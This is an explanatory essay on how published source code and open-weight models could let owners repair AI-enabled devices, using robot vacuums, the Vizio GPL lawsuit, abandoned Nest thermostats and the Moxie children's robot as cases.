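# Open-source software and open-weight models as a way for users to repair AI devices

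## What outsiders need before they can repair an AI device

An AI-enabled device is a physical product whose behaviour depends on automated decisions by software, usually a trained model, on the device or on a remote server. Examples include robot vacuums and some thermostats, cars and insulin pumps. Makers can correct many software defects after the sale with a patch, which is a change to the software or the model, but usually nobody else can. One proposal is for makers to publish the source code, which is the human-readable form of a program, and the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine what it does. Owners, volunteers and other firms could then repair and improve the devices themselves.

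Robot vacuums can have trouble detecting glass. Ecovacs' help page *Why does the robot sometimes fail to avoid obstacles?* warns that obstacle avoidance may work less well near glass panels and mirrors, and Xiaomi tells owners of its X20+ vacuum that the robot cannot always detect glass walls. Many robots measure distance by lidar, which sends out laser light and measures what comes back. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the light may pass through a pane or bounce off at an angle, and then the glass never enters the robot's map. Cameras also have trouble, because a camera pointed at glass mostly records the room behind it or a reflection.

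### The layers of the device

Such a vacuum contains a small general-purpose computer. *Nullcon 101 IoT Reversing* (Giese, 2023), a set of conference slides, describes one with a quad-core processor, 512 megabytes of memory, 4 gigabytes of storage and Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.

When the owner switches the device on, the boot software (or bootloader) runs first, checking the rest of the software and starting it. The firmware, which is software stored on the device, then runs the hardware, meaning the motors, the laser and the Wi-Fi. The application runs on top of the firmware, where it builds the map and plans the route. It passes camera pictures to a model, whose weights determine whether a patch of the picture counts as glass. The last layer is the maker's remote server, which handles the phone app, the owner's account and the updates, and for some devices also runs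 the model.

Developers of small devices often compile all of a device's software into a single file, the firmware image, according to *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Changing one line of the application then means replacing the whole image.

Still, outsiders can sometimes replace one layer without changing the others. Valetudo, a free program for robot vacuums, replaces the maker's server but keeps the maker's firmware, so the robot works without an internet connection. Because it keeps the firmware, Valetudo "cannot change anything about how the robot operates", according to its project page. An owner could use it to draw a no-go zone in front of the glass door, which would stop the collisions there, but the robot would still fail to recognise glass everywhere else.

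### The five steps of a repair

A proper repair means finding the defect and its cause, then writing a change, testing it and installing it on devices in use. Published source code helps with only some of this work.

| Step | What it requires | Is source code alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the defect | A device in use and a record of the failure | Not needed, though reading code can reveal defects too |
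| Find its cause | Source code, weights, sometimes training data | Only if the cause lies in the program |
| Write the change | For the program, source code and build scripts; for the model, weights and example pictures | No: even a change to the program needs build scripts |
| Test it | Tests, recordings and a device to try it on | No |
| Install it | A signing key or an unlocked device | No |

Outsiders need the least to find the defect. An owner who hears a robot vacuum bump into glass has found one, though a useful report also gives the lighting, the kind of glass and the software version. The version matters because the model may change. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that companies change their closed language models, which outsiders can only query, and have not always announced it, so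 an old result may no longer hold. The same can happen with a vacuum whose model runs on the maker's server. Someone with a downloaded copy of the weights can run the same model as often as necessary.

The cause is harder to find. The laser and the camera model may both have missed the pane, or the model may have marked the glass correctly and the mapping code then put it in the wrong place or discarded it as noise. A programmer with the source code can trace a fault in the mapping code. A programmer who also has the weights can run the model on photographs of the door and look at the output. If the model fails on them, the reason may lie in its training. For example, the training pictures may have included too few glass doors, or somebody may have labelled the room behind the pane instead of the pane.

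Weights alone rarely reveal what caused a fault. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a language model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders without the data can only make educated guesses. Michaelov and colleagues similarly conclude that open weights are enough to measure what a language model does, but only sometimes enough to explain the mechanism inside it. Both works concern language models, but an image model's weights are also produced by training, and nobody can reliably recover the training photographs from them. Repairers often don't need to know the full cause, though. If a model fails to detect glass, further training on pictures of glass may fix the problem.

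Guo and colleagues' fix for a wheeled research robot illustrates how much of a device one change can affect. An image model outlines the glass in the camera picture. Mapping code then searches the laser measurements for the frame around the glass, because frames give steadier readings than panes, and constructs candidate panes from it. The code rejects candidates whose angle doesn't match the angle estimated from the picture, and later removes any pane that is inconsistent with new views. To fit the image model on the robot, Guo and colleagues also shrank it until it reserved about a third less graphics memory, which reduced its accuracy somewhat. A vacuum with 512 megabytes of total memory would probably need a much smaller model.

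For the program half of such a patch, outsiders need the source code and the build scripts, which turn source code into the version that runs. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, an open-source licence reproduced in CERN's *O2 License Information*, a program's source includes the scripts for building and installing it. The model half requires fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's weights by training it further. For this, outsiders need the weights and a collection of pictures in which someone has marked the glass. The maker may keep its own pictures private, but *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) names three datasets researchers have introduced for training glass-detection models: RGB-D GSD, GW-Depth and MonoGlass3D. A repairer would have to find out whether their pictures suit a camera a few centimetres above the floor.

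Testing has to check both that the vacuum detects glass doors and that it doesn't mistake open doorways for glass, which would keep it out of the next room. Guo and colleagues divide space into small cells and require that every cell containing glass count as occupied and every cell containing no surface count as free. They drove their robot for 2.1 kilometres through nine large scenes. Given the same camera input, their method covered 82% of the glass, compared with at most 61% for earlier methods, and wrongly blocked between 5 and 17 times fewer cells per frame. Outsiders would also want to know whether the new weights have made the vacuum worse at something it used to do well, such as avoiding cables. The maker probably has recordings and tests for that, but volunteers who don't get them must build their own.

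Even a good patch can fail at installation. Moran and colleagues list what a device should check before it accepts an update, including whether it trusts the author, whether the digital signature is valid, whether the update fits this type of device and whether the update is older than the version already running. The maker creates the signature with a signing key, a secret number used to mark software as genuine. A locked device runs only software signed this way, which blocks a volunteer's firmware as well as an attacker's. The volunteer must either persuade the maker to sign the patch or find a device that the owner can unlock.

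Makers can add such a lock after the sale. Valetudo's *Supported Robots* records that the Xiaomi Vacuum-Mop 2 Ultra has had secure boot, a check of this kind at start-up, since firmware version 1167. Owners can still get in with a USB adapter, a small circuit board and almost no disassembly. On another vacuum, the Viomi V8, the attempt leaves many units permanently unusable, according to the same list. These methods also work on only one robot at a time. To reach thousands of homes, volunteers need a way to deliver updates to people who will never open the case, and a valid copy of the firmware for the robot to fall back on if an update fails.

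### Degrees of openness

Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code of open-source software under its licence. The word "open" is much less definite for models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but often not its training data or training code. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, as both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) point out. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them.

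The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. It also requires the materials a person would want for modifying the system: the weights, the complete code for training, testing and running it, and information about the training data. Developers must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they may hold back data that they cannot share. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives the legal and ethical difficulties of sharing data as the reason. This exception would matter a great deal to a vacuum maker whose training pictures show the insides of customers' homes.

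In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) sort current practice into four degrees of openness. From most to least open, these are fully open models, which are published with their training data, such as Olmo from the research institute Ai2; models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition; open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1; and partially open models. They add that the definition's rule on data remains contested. The lines between the degrees are also blurred, since OpenAI's gpt-oss is in the lowest group even though anyone can download its weights.

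Open weights are enough to fine-tune the vacuum's model. A good description of the training data would show whether glass doors were in it. Outsiders would need the data itself to retrain the maker's model from scratch or, as Nobel and colleagues stress, to transfer what it learned to a different design. None of the four degrees includes a signing key, so an owner may be free to study and retrain a fully open model but still be unable to install the new version on the robot.

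The degree of openness also affects how repairs spread. In open-source software, a volunteer sends a change upstream, to the project where the software originates. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, accepts or rejects it. If it is accepted, downstream products, which are built from the project, can adopt it. Nobel and colleagues argue that this cannot work for a model with only open weights, because contributors cannot predict what a change will do without experimenting on the training data. That seems too strong for a small image model, since a maintainer could run the proposed weights on recorded drives and count the collisions. But nobody can review a million altered numbers line by line as they would a code patch, and volunteers may have to repeat their fine-tuning each time the upstream model changes.

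### The case for openness, and the objections

In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for letting outsiders help fix software: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He was explaining why Linux had so few bugs even though so many people were changing it at once. He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, insisted that these are usually two different people and that finding the problem is harder. Raymond reasoned that each additional user strains a program in a slightly different way, and that people hunting for bugs hardly need to coordinate.

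The glass door fits this well. Thousands of homes have different panes, frames and afternoon light, more variety than any maker can reproduce in a test room. One owner records the failure, and another who knows lidar recognises it. However, Raymond's main evidence was a single project with an exceptional number of contributors, and an unpopular vacuum may attract none. Willison (2026) observes in *My comment on Devtools must be open source* that even expert programmers have mostly used the freedom to modify software by relying on other people to do it. He thinks AI has changed this, because a coding assistant can now explain an unfamiliar program or get it to build while he does something else. If he is right, a repair needs fewer people looking at the code than it did when Raymond wrote.

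Openness also lets users repair a device after its end of support, the date after which the maker stops issuing patches or running the servers that the device needs. Every product reaches that date, and a vacuum's motors may outlast it by years. Users wanted to make their own repairs before devices had AI. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends open-source licences, early activists demanded the source code of their printers because they wanted to fix the bugs and reinstall the firmware. Openness would also let the residents of an apartment block tune a vacuum's model to their sliding glass doors, which a maker that sells worldwide has little reason to do. Finally, owners would no longer depend on one supplier. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes this point about organisations that use open-weight models, and it also applies to a hotel with two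 hundred vacuums that would like to hire a different firm to fix them.

R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* raises three objections to open AI models that also apply to devices. Attackers can search published code for vulnerabilities. Once several parties have changed a device, it is unclear who is responsible for what it does. A maker that gives away its code and weights may lose the revenue meant to pay for developing them.

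## Vizio televisions: a right to source code, but perhaps not to install it

Some makers have to publish source code because they built their products on other people's software. The programmers who write open-source software keep the copyright and set the terms for its use. Permissive licences, such as the BSD licences, let a maker put the code in a product and keep its own version secret. A copyleft licence also lets the maker use the code for free, but requires that anyone who gets the product can also get the source, including the maker's changes.

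The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Linux uses version 2, from 1991. A company that sells a device containing software under this version can either ship the source code with it or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply the code to anyone who asks. This affects many products. Samsung and Roku televisions run versions of Linux, and the router maker TP-Link has a web page where anyone can download the GPL code in its products (Gloor 2026, *Open-Source Software Is Already Running Your TV, Router, And Car*).

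Copyleft's best-known early success also involved a router. Linksys began selling the WRT54G, a home Wi-Fi router, in late 2002. Programmers soon noticed that it ran Linux, and after they complained, Linksys published the source in 2003. Volunteers used that code to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system for routers. OpenWrt now supports many models from different makers, including old ones that the makers no longer patch. It no longer supports the WRT54G itself, which has too little memory to run current versions. Unlike many later devices, the WRT54G did not check firmware for a signature, so anyone who could build a new version could also install it.

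### A buyer sues

The Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018. According to the Conservancy's case page, it wanted to develop a version of the operating system that owners could customise and that didn't track their viewing for advertising. The television ran Linux, so the Conservancy asked Vizio for the source code. The code it received was incomplete, and PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the complete code.

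The two sides still disagree about what is missing. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) lists the Conservancy's complaints that Vizio has not supplied the complete source, the scripts for compiling and installing it, or the files an owner would need to combine Vizio's programs with modified versions of certain shared libraries, which are under the Lesser GPL, a less strict variant of the GPL. In *Why doesn't VIZIO just comply?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, tbird20d (2026) guessed that the real dispute was over the program that installs signed firmware. Another commenter replied that much more was missing, including the source for at least half a dozen add-on modules for Linux labeled GPL.

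A third commenter in that discussion pointed out that Vizio has a commercial reason to resist. If television makers expect their growth to come from advertising, an owner who can install different software and remove the advertisements threatens their business.

The Conservancy sued Vizio in a California state court on 19 October 2021. When a company breaks a software licence, the copyright holder usually sues. Linux's copyright holders are programmers who may have neither the money nor the wish to sue a television maker, so the Conservancy sued as a purchaser. It argued that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that buyers can enforce it as third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who benefit from the contract. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that the suit asks only for the source code, not for money.

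If that argument succeeds, millions of owners could demand source code without waiting for a programmer to sue. Vizio first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law overrides this kind of contract claim. A federal judge sent it back in 2022, finding that the claim included an element that copyright law doesn't cover. Vizio then repeated its argument in state court and added that the GPL has no third-party beneficiaries. The state judge denied its motion to end the case in December 2023. In an August 2025 filing, Vizio (2025) still called the Conservancy a "purported third-party beneficiary".

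On 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling, which shows the lawyers before a hearing how the judge is leaning. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings*, she granted one of the three points in the Conservancy's motion and denied the other two. The point she granted was that Vizio has a duty to give the Conservancy the complete source code for the copyleft software on its television, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). The ruling was not final, and two months later she left the matter to a jury.

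### The ruling on reinstallation

Before that, Leal decided a motion in which Vizio asked whether the licences oblige it to supply the information people need to install modified software back on its televisions "while ensuring the TVs continue to function properly". She ruled on 23 December 2025 that they do not.

The Conservancy relied on the definition of source code in version 2, which includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation of the executable". The phrase seems to imply that owners can install the software, since an installation script would otherwise be of little use to them. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Leal interpreted it more narrowly. She found that the licence unambiguously requires Vizio to let people obtain the source and revise it "for use in other applications", but not to let them reinstall it on the television and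 keep the television working. She reasoned that such a duty could easily have been written into the licence. California courts add unwritten terms to a contract only when the need is obvious, and she saw no basis for adding this one.

Vizio also argued, in case the judge found version 2 of the GPL ambiguous, that version 3's explicit rule about installation suggests version 2 has none. The judge did not find version 2 ambiguous, and her reasoning does not depend on this argument.

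The disagreement about the ruling's reach comes from how Vizio worded its question, which combined installing changed software with keeping the television working afterwards. The Software Freedom Conservancy denies that it ever asked for the television to keep working. Its *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) gives the example of someone who installs Linux on a Windows laptop and doesn't expect Microsoft Word to keep working. The Conservancy would likewise accept an installation method that erased Vizio's own television application, as long as the owner ended up with a working Linux system. It concludes that the judge rejected a claim nobody had made, and that Vizio still owes its customers the installation scripts.

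Linus Torvalds took the ruling to mean much more. In *GPLv2 affirmation* (2025), he wrote that it confirmed his long-held view that version 2 makes companies publish source code but does not make them open up their hardware. The law firm Baker Botts also tells companies in *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) that version 2 does not require them to permit reinstallation.

Parts of the order support each side. Its main statements about reinstallation also mention keeping the television, or all the original features, working, which supports the Conservancy. But if the installation scripts exist only so that people can use the code in other applications, Vizio seems to have no duty to let owners install anything on the television itself. The Conservancy complains that Judge Leal answered the wrong question, but earlier in the case it had told Vizio that an ordinarily skilled person should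 be able to install the compiled software on the same device "such that all features of the original program are retained". Leal could reasonably conclude from this that the Conservancy had raised the issue, although the "original program" may mean only the open-source program and not everything on the television. Other courts are free to disagree with her, since California trial court rulings set no precedent.

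### A trial still to come

The trial should have started on 12 January 2026, but the court postponed it because an older case needed more time, Kühn reported. On 17 February Leal ruled that a jury would have to settle the remaining disputes. Baker Botts describes two. One is whether buyers can enforce the GPL, which depends partly on disputed evidence about what the licence was for. The other is whether Vizio made a direct promise to the Conservancy. Vizio's televisions have a menu that offers source code on request, and the Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. The two sides disagree about when this happened and who made the request.

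The Conservancy also has to prove that Vizio's conduct harmed it. Baker Botts thinks this may be difficult for a group that wants to promote open source rather than recover money, though the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

The court set the new trial for 10 August 2026. The Conservancy's case page gave the trial date as August when Baker Botts consulted it in April. In early December 2026 the page listed the case as ongoing and the trial date as "late 2026", so the trial has probably been delayed again. The last ruling with a confirmed date is the one of 17 February, and whether a buyer can demand the source code remains undecided.

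### Version 2 and version 3

The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, published version 3 in 2007, partly in response to TiVo, a digital video recorder that ran Linux. By the usual account, TiVo published its source code as version 2 required, but its recorders would not run modified versions. The Conservancy disputes this and says TiVo did let owners install new firmware, though those who did lost TiVo's own software.

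A maker that sells a consumer product containing software under version 3 must supply "installation information", which covers the methods, keys and anything else an owner needs to install and run a modified version. The rule exempts products whose software nobody can replace, not even the maker. A maker can comply without publishing its own signing key, which an attacker could use to sign malicious firmware for every television of the same model. It could instead let each owner switch off the signature check, or add their own key, on a single device. Version 3 doesn't guarantee that everything else on the device will keep working after an owner installs modified software. According to the Conservancy, it even allows a maker to disable its proprietary software in that case, under certain conditions.

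Torvalds kept Linux on version 2 of its licence because he wants the licence to cover only the software. He thinks it shouldn't cover the hardware Linux runs on, just as it doesn't cover the applications that run on Linux. Changing the licence now would be nearly impossible anyway, because everyone who owns copyright in part of Linux would have to agree, and some of them have died.

Theodore Ts'o, another Linux developer, gave a more practical reason when replying to Torvalds. He supports a right to repair but wants legislators to create it. If activists use the GPL to coerce companies, he argued, the companies will switch to code under BSD licences, and Linux will lose contributors without repair getting any easier. Companies do treat copyleft as a risk. After the December ruling, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) urged them to make sure that open-source software did not oblige them to disclose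 their own source code. The Conservancy replied to Ts'o that it always tries friendly persuasion first and that most companies do nothing until someone forces them. Vizio's conduct supports the Conservancy on this point. Even Torvalds, who called the Conservancy's legal arguments bogus, accepted that Vizio had at first failed to publish its source and that it apparently took the lawsuit to change that.

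### What an owner can do with the code

Suppose an owner discovers that a fault in the Wi-Fi driver, the part of Linux that controls the Wi-Fi chip, keeps disconnecting the television. With complete source code, the owner can correct the fault and compile a new version, but the television won't run it if it is locked. The owner can still send the correction to Vizio or the Linux developers and hope that Vizio includes it in an official update, but there will be no such updates after support ends.

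Being free to use the code elsewhere doesn't help much with a repair. One reader pointed out to Torvalds that the parts of Linux written for particular hardware are useless unless people can load the changed version on the same model of device. Another noted that owners who can't install what they compile also can't confirm that the published source matches the software on the device, so a repairer could spend days correcting a version that the television doesn't run.

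Copyleft also covers only some of the layers in an AI-enabled device. A GPL request to the maker of a robot vacuum that runs Linux would produce the Linux source code, probably with the drivers for the motors and the laser. It would not normally produce the application that builds the map, if the maker wrote that as a separate program, or the weights of the model that fails to recognise glass. Even if the Conservancy won completely, owners would therefore still be mostly unable to fix the glass-door fault unless the maker chose to publish the rest. Owners who try to bypass the signature check themselves may also violate the US law against breaking digital locks.

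## Nest thermostats and Moxie robots: repair after the maker ends support

If a maker turns off its servers at the end of support, a device can lose functions overnight even though nothing in it has broken. Volunteers built a replacement for the Google server that early Nest thermostats relied on, without Google's help. Moxie, a talking robot for children, also got a replacement server. Former employees of its maker, Embodied, wrote it, and the company sent out one last update so that the robots could use it.

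### What Google turned off

The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, works out a heating schedule from how a household adjusts the temperature. Google, which owns Nest, ended support for the first two generations on 25 October 2025, after announcing the date in April. These thermostats still control the heating, and owners can still change the temperature and schedule on the device itself.

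Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* lists what owners lost. They can no longer check or control the thermostat from a phone, receive notifications or use a voice assistant. Home/Away Assist, which adjusts the temperature when people leave or return, no longer works. Nest Protect, Google's smoke alarm, is no longer linked to the thermostat and cannot trigger an emergency shut-off. Google also stopped issuing security updates.

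Google said in *Upcoming end of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st and 2nd gen)* that the early hardware had made the products increasingly difficult to update. That is a better reason to stop adding features to a thermostat designed in 2011 than to end remote control, which already worked on that hardware, though Google would have had to keep a server secure for devices it no longer patched. Google offered US owners a fourth-generation model for $149.99, nearly half off.

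### A replacement for Google's server

Within two weeks, the developer Cody Kociemba released No Longer Evil, which restores remote control. Owners' phones had always reached the thermostat through Google's server, so Kociemba needed to replace that server. He reverse-engineered the Nest API (application programming interface) by working out which messages the thermostat and Google's server exchanged, then wrote a server that sends the same kinds of replies.

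The thermostat also has to contact the new server instead of Google's, and Android Central's *Your unsupported Nest thermostat might be saved by this free, open-source project* (2025) describes how. The owner puts the thermostat into DFU mode, a start-up state for loading new software, and installs a modified bootloader and modified parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. These redirect the thermostat's traffic to No Longer Evil. The rest of Google's software runs as before because the new server's replies are in the format it requires. After opening an account on the project's website, the owner can set the temperature from any phone or computer.

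No Longer Evil replaces the same layer in Nest thermostats that Valetudo replaces in robot vacuums, and it has the same limitation. It restores functions that depended on the server, but a thermostat that was bad at learning a household's schedule will still be bad at it. Kociemba didn't have Google's source code, so he had to reconstruct the messages.

The project warned people not to try the software on a thermostat they relied on for heating or cooling. Owners also had to place a good deal of trust in the developer at first, because they couldn't inspect the source code. According to Android Authority's *Old Nest Thermostats can get back online with this third-party project* (2025), Kociemba released the compiled firmware on the code-sharing site GitHub and planned to publish the source for both the firmware and the server a week or two later. Owners would depend on one developer instead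 of Google until the server's source was available, which would let a competent owner run a private copy at home.

Once owners had connected their thermostats to his server, Kociemba began receiving large numbers of logs from their homes. The logs recorded manual temperature changes, whether somebody was in the room and when sunlight fell on the thermostat, according to Android Authority's *Google pulled the plug on old Nest thermostats* (2025). He turned this reporting off, but thermostats that owners had not converted were still sending such logs to Google.

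Google replied that the logs were not tied to a user account, that it used them for "service and issue tracking", and that owners could stop sending them by disconnecting the thermostat from Wi-Fi. Kociemba objected that Google could no longer use the logs to help these customers, since it had ended support. Google may still learn something from them for its newer thermostats, but the owners get nothing in return. An owner who switches to a volunteer's server, however, has to trust that volunteer with the same information.

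### The bounty, and the law on digital locks

Kociemba was competing for a prize from the Fulu Foundation (Freedom from Unethical Limitations on Users). Right-to-repair advocates Louis Rossmann and Kevin O'Reilly founded the non-profit, which pays people to remove restrictions from products or revive products that makers have abandoned. Roberts (2025), in *$100K In Bounties Offered To Revive Abandoned Smart Products*, reported that Google's software locks stopped Nest owners from installing their own software, so an entrant also had to get past those locks.

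Fulu offers $10,000 for the first working fix for a device and matches donations up to another $10,000, according to TechSpot. Team Dinosaur submitted a working Nest fix shortly before Kociemba did, but Fulu paid both of them about $14,000. O'Reilly said Fulu did not expect to do this regularly but wanted to support everyone who had taken on the work and the risk in the first round.

The risk comes from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. The section forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including a device's firmware. It also forbids making or distributing tools designed mainly for bypassing such locks. An owner can therefore break the law without copying anything, just by getting past the password or encryption on a device they bought.

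Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on bypassing software locks. The exemptions adopted in October 2024, which run until October 2027, include one for repairing consumer devices. It lets people bypass a software lock on a lawfully acquired device when this is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair it. Repair means returning the device to its original specifications, or to later ones the maker authorised. Restoring remote control to a Nest seems to fit that definition fairly well, but adding a function the thermostat never had would be harder to defend.

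Another exemption covers good-faith security research. Researchers may bypass locks to test for, investigate or correct security flaws if they work in a setting designed to avoid harm to the public and use the results mainly to make such devices safer. A researcher could use the exemption to look for vulnerabilities in an abandoned thermostat, but it isn't meant for someone who wants to restore the phone controls.

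Neither exemption lets anyone distribute a tool, because Congress let the Librarian make exceptions only to the ban on bypassing locks. Fulu's bounty for a way around the encryption that prevents people from replacing the Xbox Series X's disc drive had grown to more than $30,000. The repair exemption allows console owners to bypass a lock to repair or replace that drive, but few could work out the method themselves, and anyone who shares a tool for it may violate the separate ban on distributing tools. The statute has a narrow exception for tools that make independently written programs work with each other. The developer of a replacement server might be able to rely on it, but would have to persuade a court.

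Developers have reacted to this uncertainty differently. Kociemba published his work. Lorenzo Rizzotti, an Italian student, won Fulu's second bounty by getting Molekule air purifiers to accept other companies' filters, which the purifiers had rejected because the filters lacked Molekule's chip. He proved to Fulu that his method worked but didn't release it because he feared legal consequences. Fulu still paid him, since O'Reilly considers drawing attention to Section 1201 at least as important as releasing particular fixes.

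Fulu's 2026 bounty for Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and home cameras, has gone less well. In February, Ring advertised Search Party, which uses AI to look for lost dogs in footage from neighbourhood cameras, and many viewers worried that it could also search for people. Fulu then offered $10,000 for a way to run the cameras without sending any footage to Amazon, as Cluley reported in *$10,000 bounty offered if you can hack Ring cameras* (2026). The prize had passed $11,000 when Futurism published *Bounty Huntin'*.

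Nobody seems to have claimed Fulu's bounty. In *Free the Ring*, Jordan, who makes videos about technology, describes two months of work on Ring cameras. The most promising model had a tiny 20-pin connector that probably gives access to the software, but no cable he could buy fitted it. He tried to solder wires to the pins instead and ruined the connectors on four cameras. Fulu had relaxed its terms by then, but it still wanted a method that ordinary owners could use, and Jordan concluded that this kind of soldering would never qualify. He also worried that publishing a method might break the user agreement and the US law against unauthorised computer access.

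Jordan calls Ring's hardware security exceptionally good and says it protects the owner if a thief takes the doorbell. The same security may also prevent volunteers from doing for Ring what they did for Nest. If Amazon ends support for these cameras, owners will probably need the company's help to keep them working.

### Moxie's last update

Moxie is a 15-inch robot with an animated face. Embodied released it in 2020 to help children between five and ten practise social and emotional skills through games, reading and conversation. It cost about $800. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a financing round at the last minute. Moxie needed a language model on remote servers to hold a conversation, and Embodied could no longer pay for it. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of crying children saying goodbye to the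 robot.

Some parents asked Embodied to make the technology open source. In a reply quoted by OSnews, the company said former members of its technical team were working on OpenMoxie, a server application that owners could run on their own computers. Embodied said it would also publish the source code. The finished application came out in January 2025.

Moxie owners had to update their robots quickly. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to customers, told them to install update 24.10.803 before the company's servers stopped, which would be by 30 January at the latest. The letter says a robot needed the update to be compatible with OpenMoxie, but does not explain what the update changed. To set up OpenMoxie, the owner shows the robot a QR code, and the robot then connects to the owner's computer instead of Embodied's. The update was presumably needed because earlier versions of the robot's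 software could not do this.

Only Embodied could send the update, because the robots downloaded updates from its servers. A robot that was switched off throughout that January missed it. In *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, Chris, an owner of two Moxies, told another forum member that a brand-new robot probably wouldn't work with OpenMoxie for this reason. The owner of such a robot would have to find another way to change its software before the public source code could help.

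According to DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's repository, the owner installs the new server on a PC, a Mac or a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small, cheap computer) on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot. The server stores the schedule and settings and exchanges messages with the robot. When a child speaks, the server uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to turn the recording into text. It then sends a prompt to one of OpenAI's language models and passes the answer back to the robot. Much of the original content still works, including the daily missions, but several newer activities are missing.

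OpenMoxie is only partly local because it relies on OpenAI for speech recognition and chat, which owners must pay for through their own accounts. If OpenAI closes an owner's account or changes the service, the robot could again lose its ability to converse. A programmer could modify the published source code to send these requests to open-weight models on a home computer instead. The robot would then no longer depend on a remote server, but the owner would need a computer fast enough to answer before a child loses interest.

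### Who answers the child now

According to Mozilla's privacy review, Moxie's conversations used OpenAI's technology before the shutdown. The OpenMoxie documentation does not name the model that replaced Embodied's service. The omission matters because a different model, or the same one with a different prompt, may answer a worried child quite differently.

Embodied had put considerable work into controlling what Moxie said. In Amazon's *3 Tips on how to think about robotics for your business* (2022), Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, explained that a children's product cannot say anything inappropriate, but that families disagree about what that means. A joke about Bart Simpson might be acceptable in one home but not in another. Embodied designed and trained its own neural network to deal with this. Pirjanian also said in IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps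 Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, "We don't want people just haphazardly putting content on the robot".

With OpenMoxie, a parent can write new conversations, drop activities that a child dislikes and change the schedule. The documentation doesn't mention a content filter to replace Embodied's. The remaining protections are any safeguards OpenAI has built into its models and service, the instructions in the prompt, and the parent. According to Embodied's letter, owners use OpenMoxie at their own risk, and Embodied accepts no liability for damages.

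Chris used an administration page to put the robots into a permanent chat mode, which stopped them from regularly suggesting missions. An adult who enjoys talking to a robot may well prefer this, but a seven-year-old loses much of what Embodied designed to teach social skills and is left with open-ended conversation with a language model. Parents can now correct Moxie's behaviour themselves, but many had paid $800 partly so that specialists would do it.

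Switching to OpenMoxie also has mixed effects on privacy. Under Embodied, the robot stopped working if a parent withdrew consent to data collection, according to Mozilla. That condition ended when the company's servers shut down. But IEEE Spectrum reported that Embodied had anonymised the data it sent to the cloud, using a key that the parent chose. OpenMoxie sends requests under the parent's own OpenAI account, and Chris had to give OpenAI a name, an address and card details to open one.

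In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied how the shutdown affected families through a qualitative analysis of Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. They found that the company had missed opportunities to prepare people for the robot's last conversations. Parents had to handle the emotional and technical work themselves, explaining the loss to a child while learning to run a server. The researchers propose a planned farewell to help children detach from the robot. People who post online about a shutdown are probably more upset, or more technically capable, than the average owner, so the study doesn't show how typical these experiences were.

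Nobody seems to have published a count of the robots OpenMoxie saved. Downloads would be a poor measure, because one server can run several robots and people may install the software without getting any robot to work. Chris's two robots are evidence that the method works for a patient owner without much technical experience. Chris missed the deadline for saving the robots' progress, later bought a laptop, reinstalled one program several times and had to correct a setting when the computer's network address changed.

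### Why some makers help and others don't

The maker is paid once, at the sale, but support costs money for as long as people use the product. With Moxie, this cost was unusually direct because Embodied had to pay for the computation behind each answer. Some parents offered to pay far more for a subscription than the company had considered charging. Bradley and Barrera (2023) write in *Escaping Vendor Mortality* that paid updates can give a maker a reason to continue support, but that the updates still stop if the company goes out of business.

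A maker may also earn more if an old device stops being useful. Google's discount on a new thermostat partly compensated owners, but it was also a sales offer, and a household happy with No Longer Evil has less reason to accept it. Ring's subscriptions create a similar conflict, because a camera that stores its footage on the owner's computer doesn't need paid cloud storage and sends Amazon no video. This doesn't prove why Google or Amazon made any particular decision, but neither had an obvious commercial reason to help the volunteers.

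Embodied no longer had such reasons to refuse, because it had no new robot to sell and no subscriptions to protect. Its former staff also wanted to keep Moxie working. Its release is therefore weak evidence of what a healthy company would do. A failing company may also have no money or staff left to prepare a release, and Moxie's owners were lucky that a few engineers did the work anyway.

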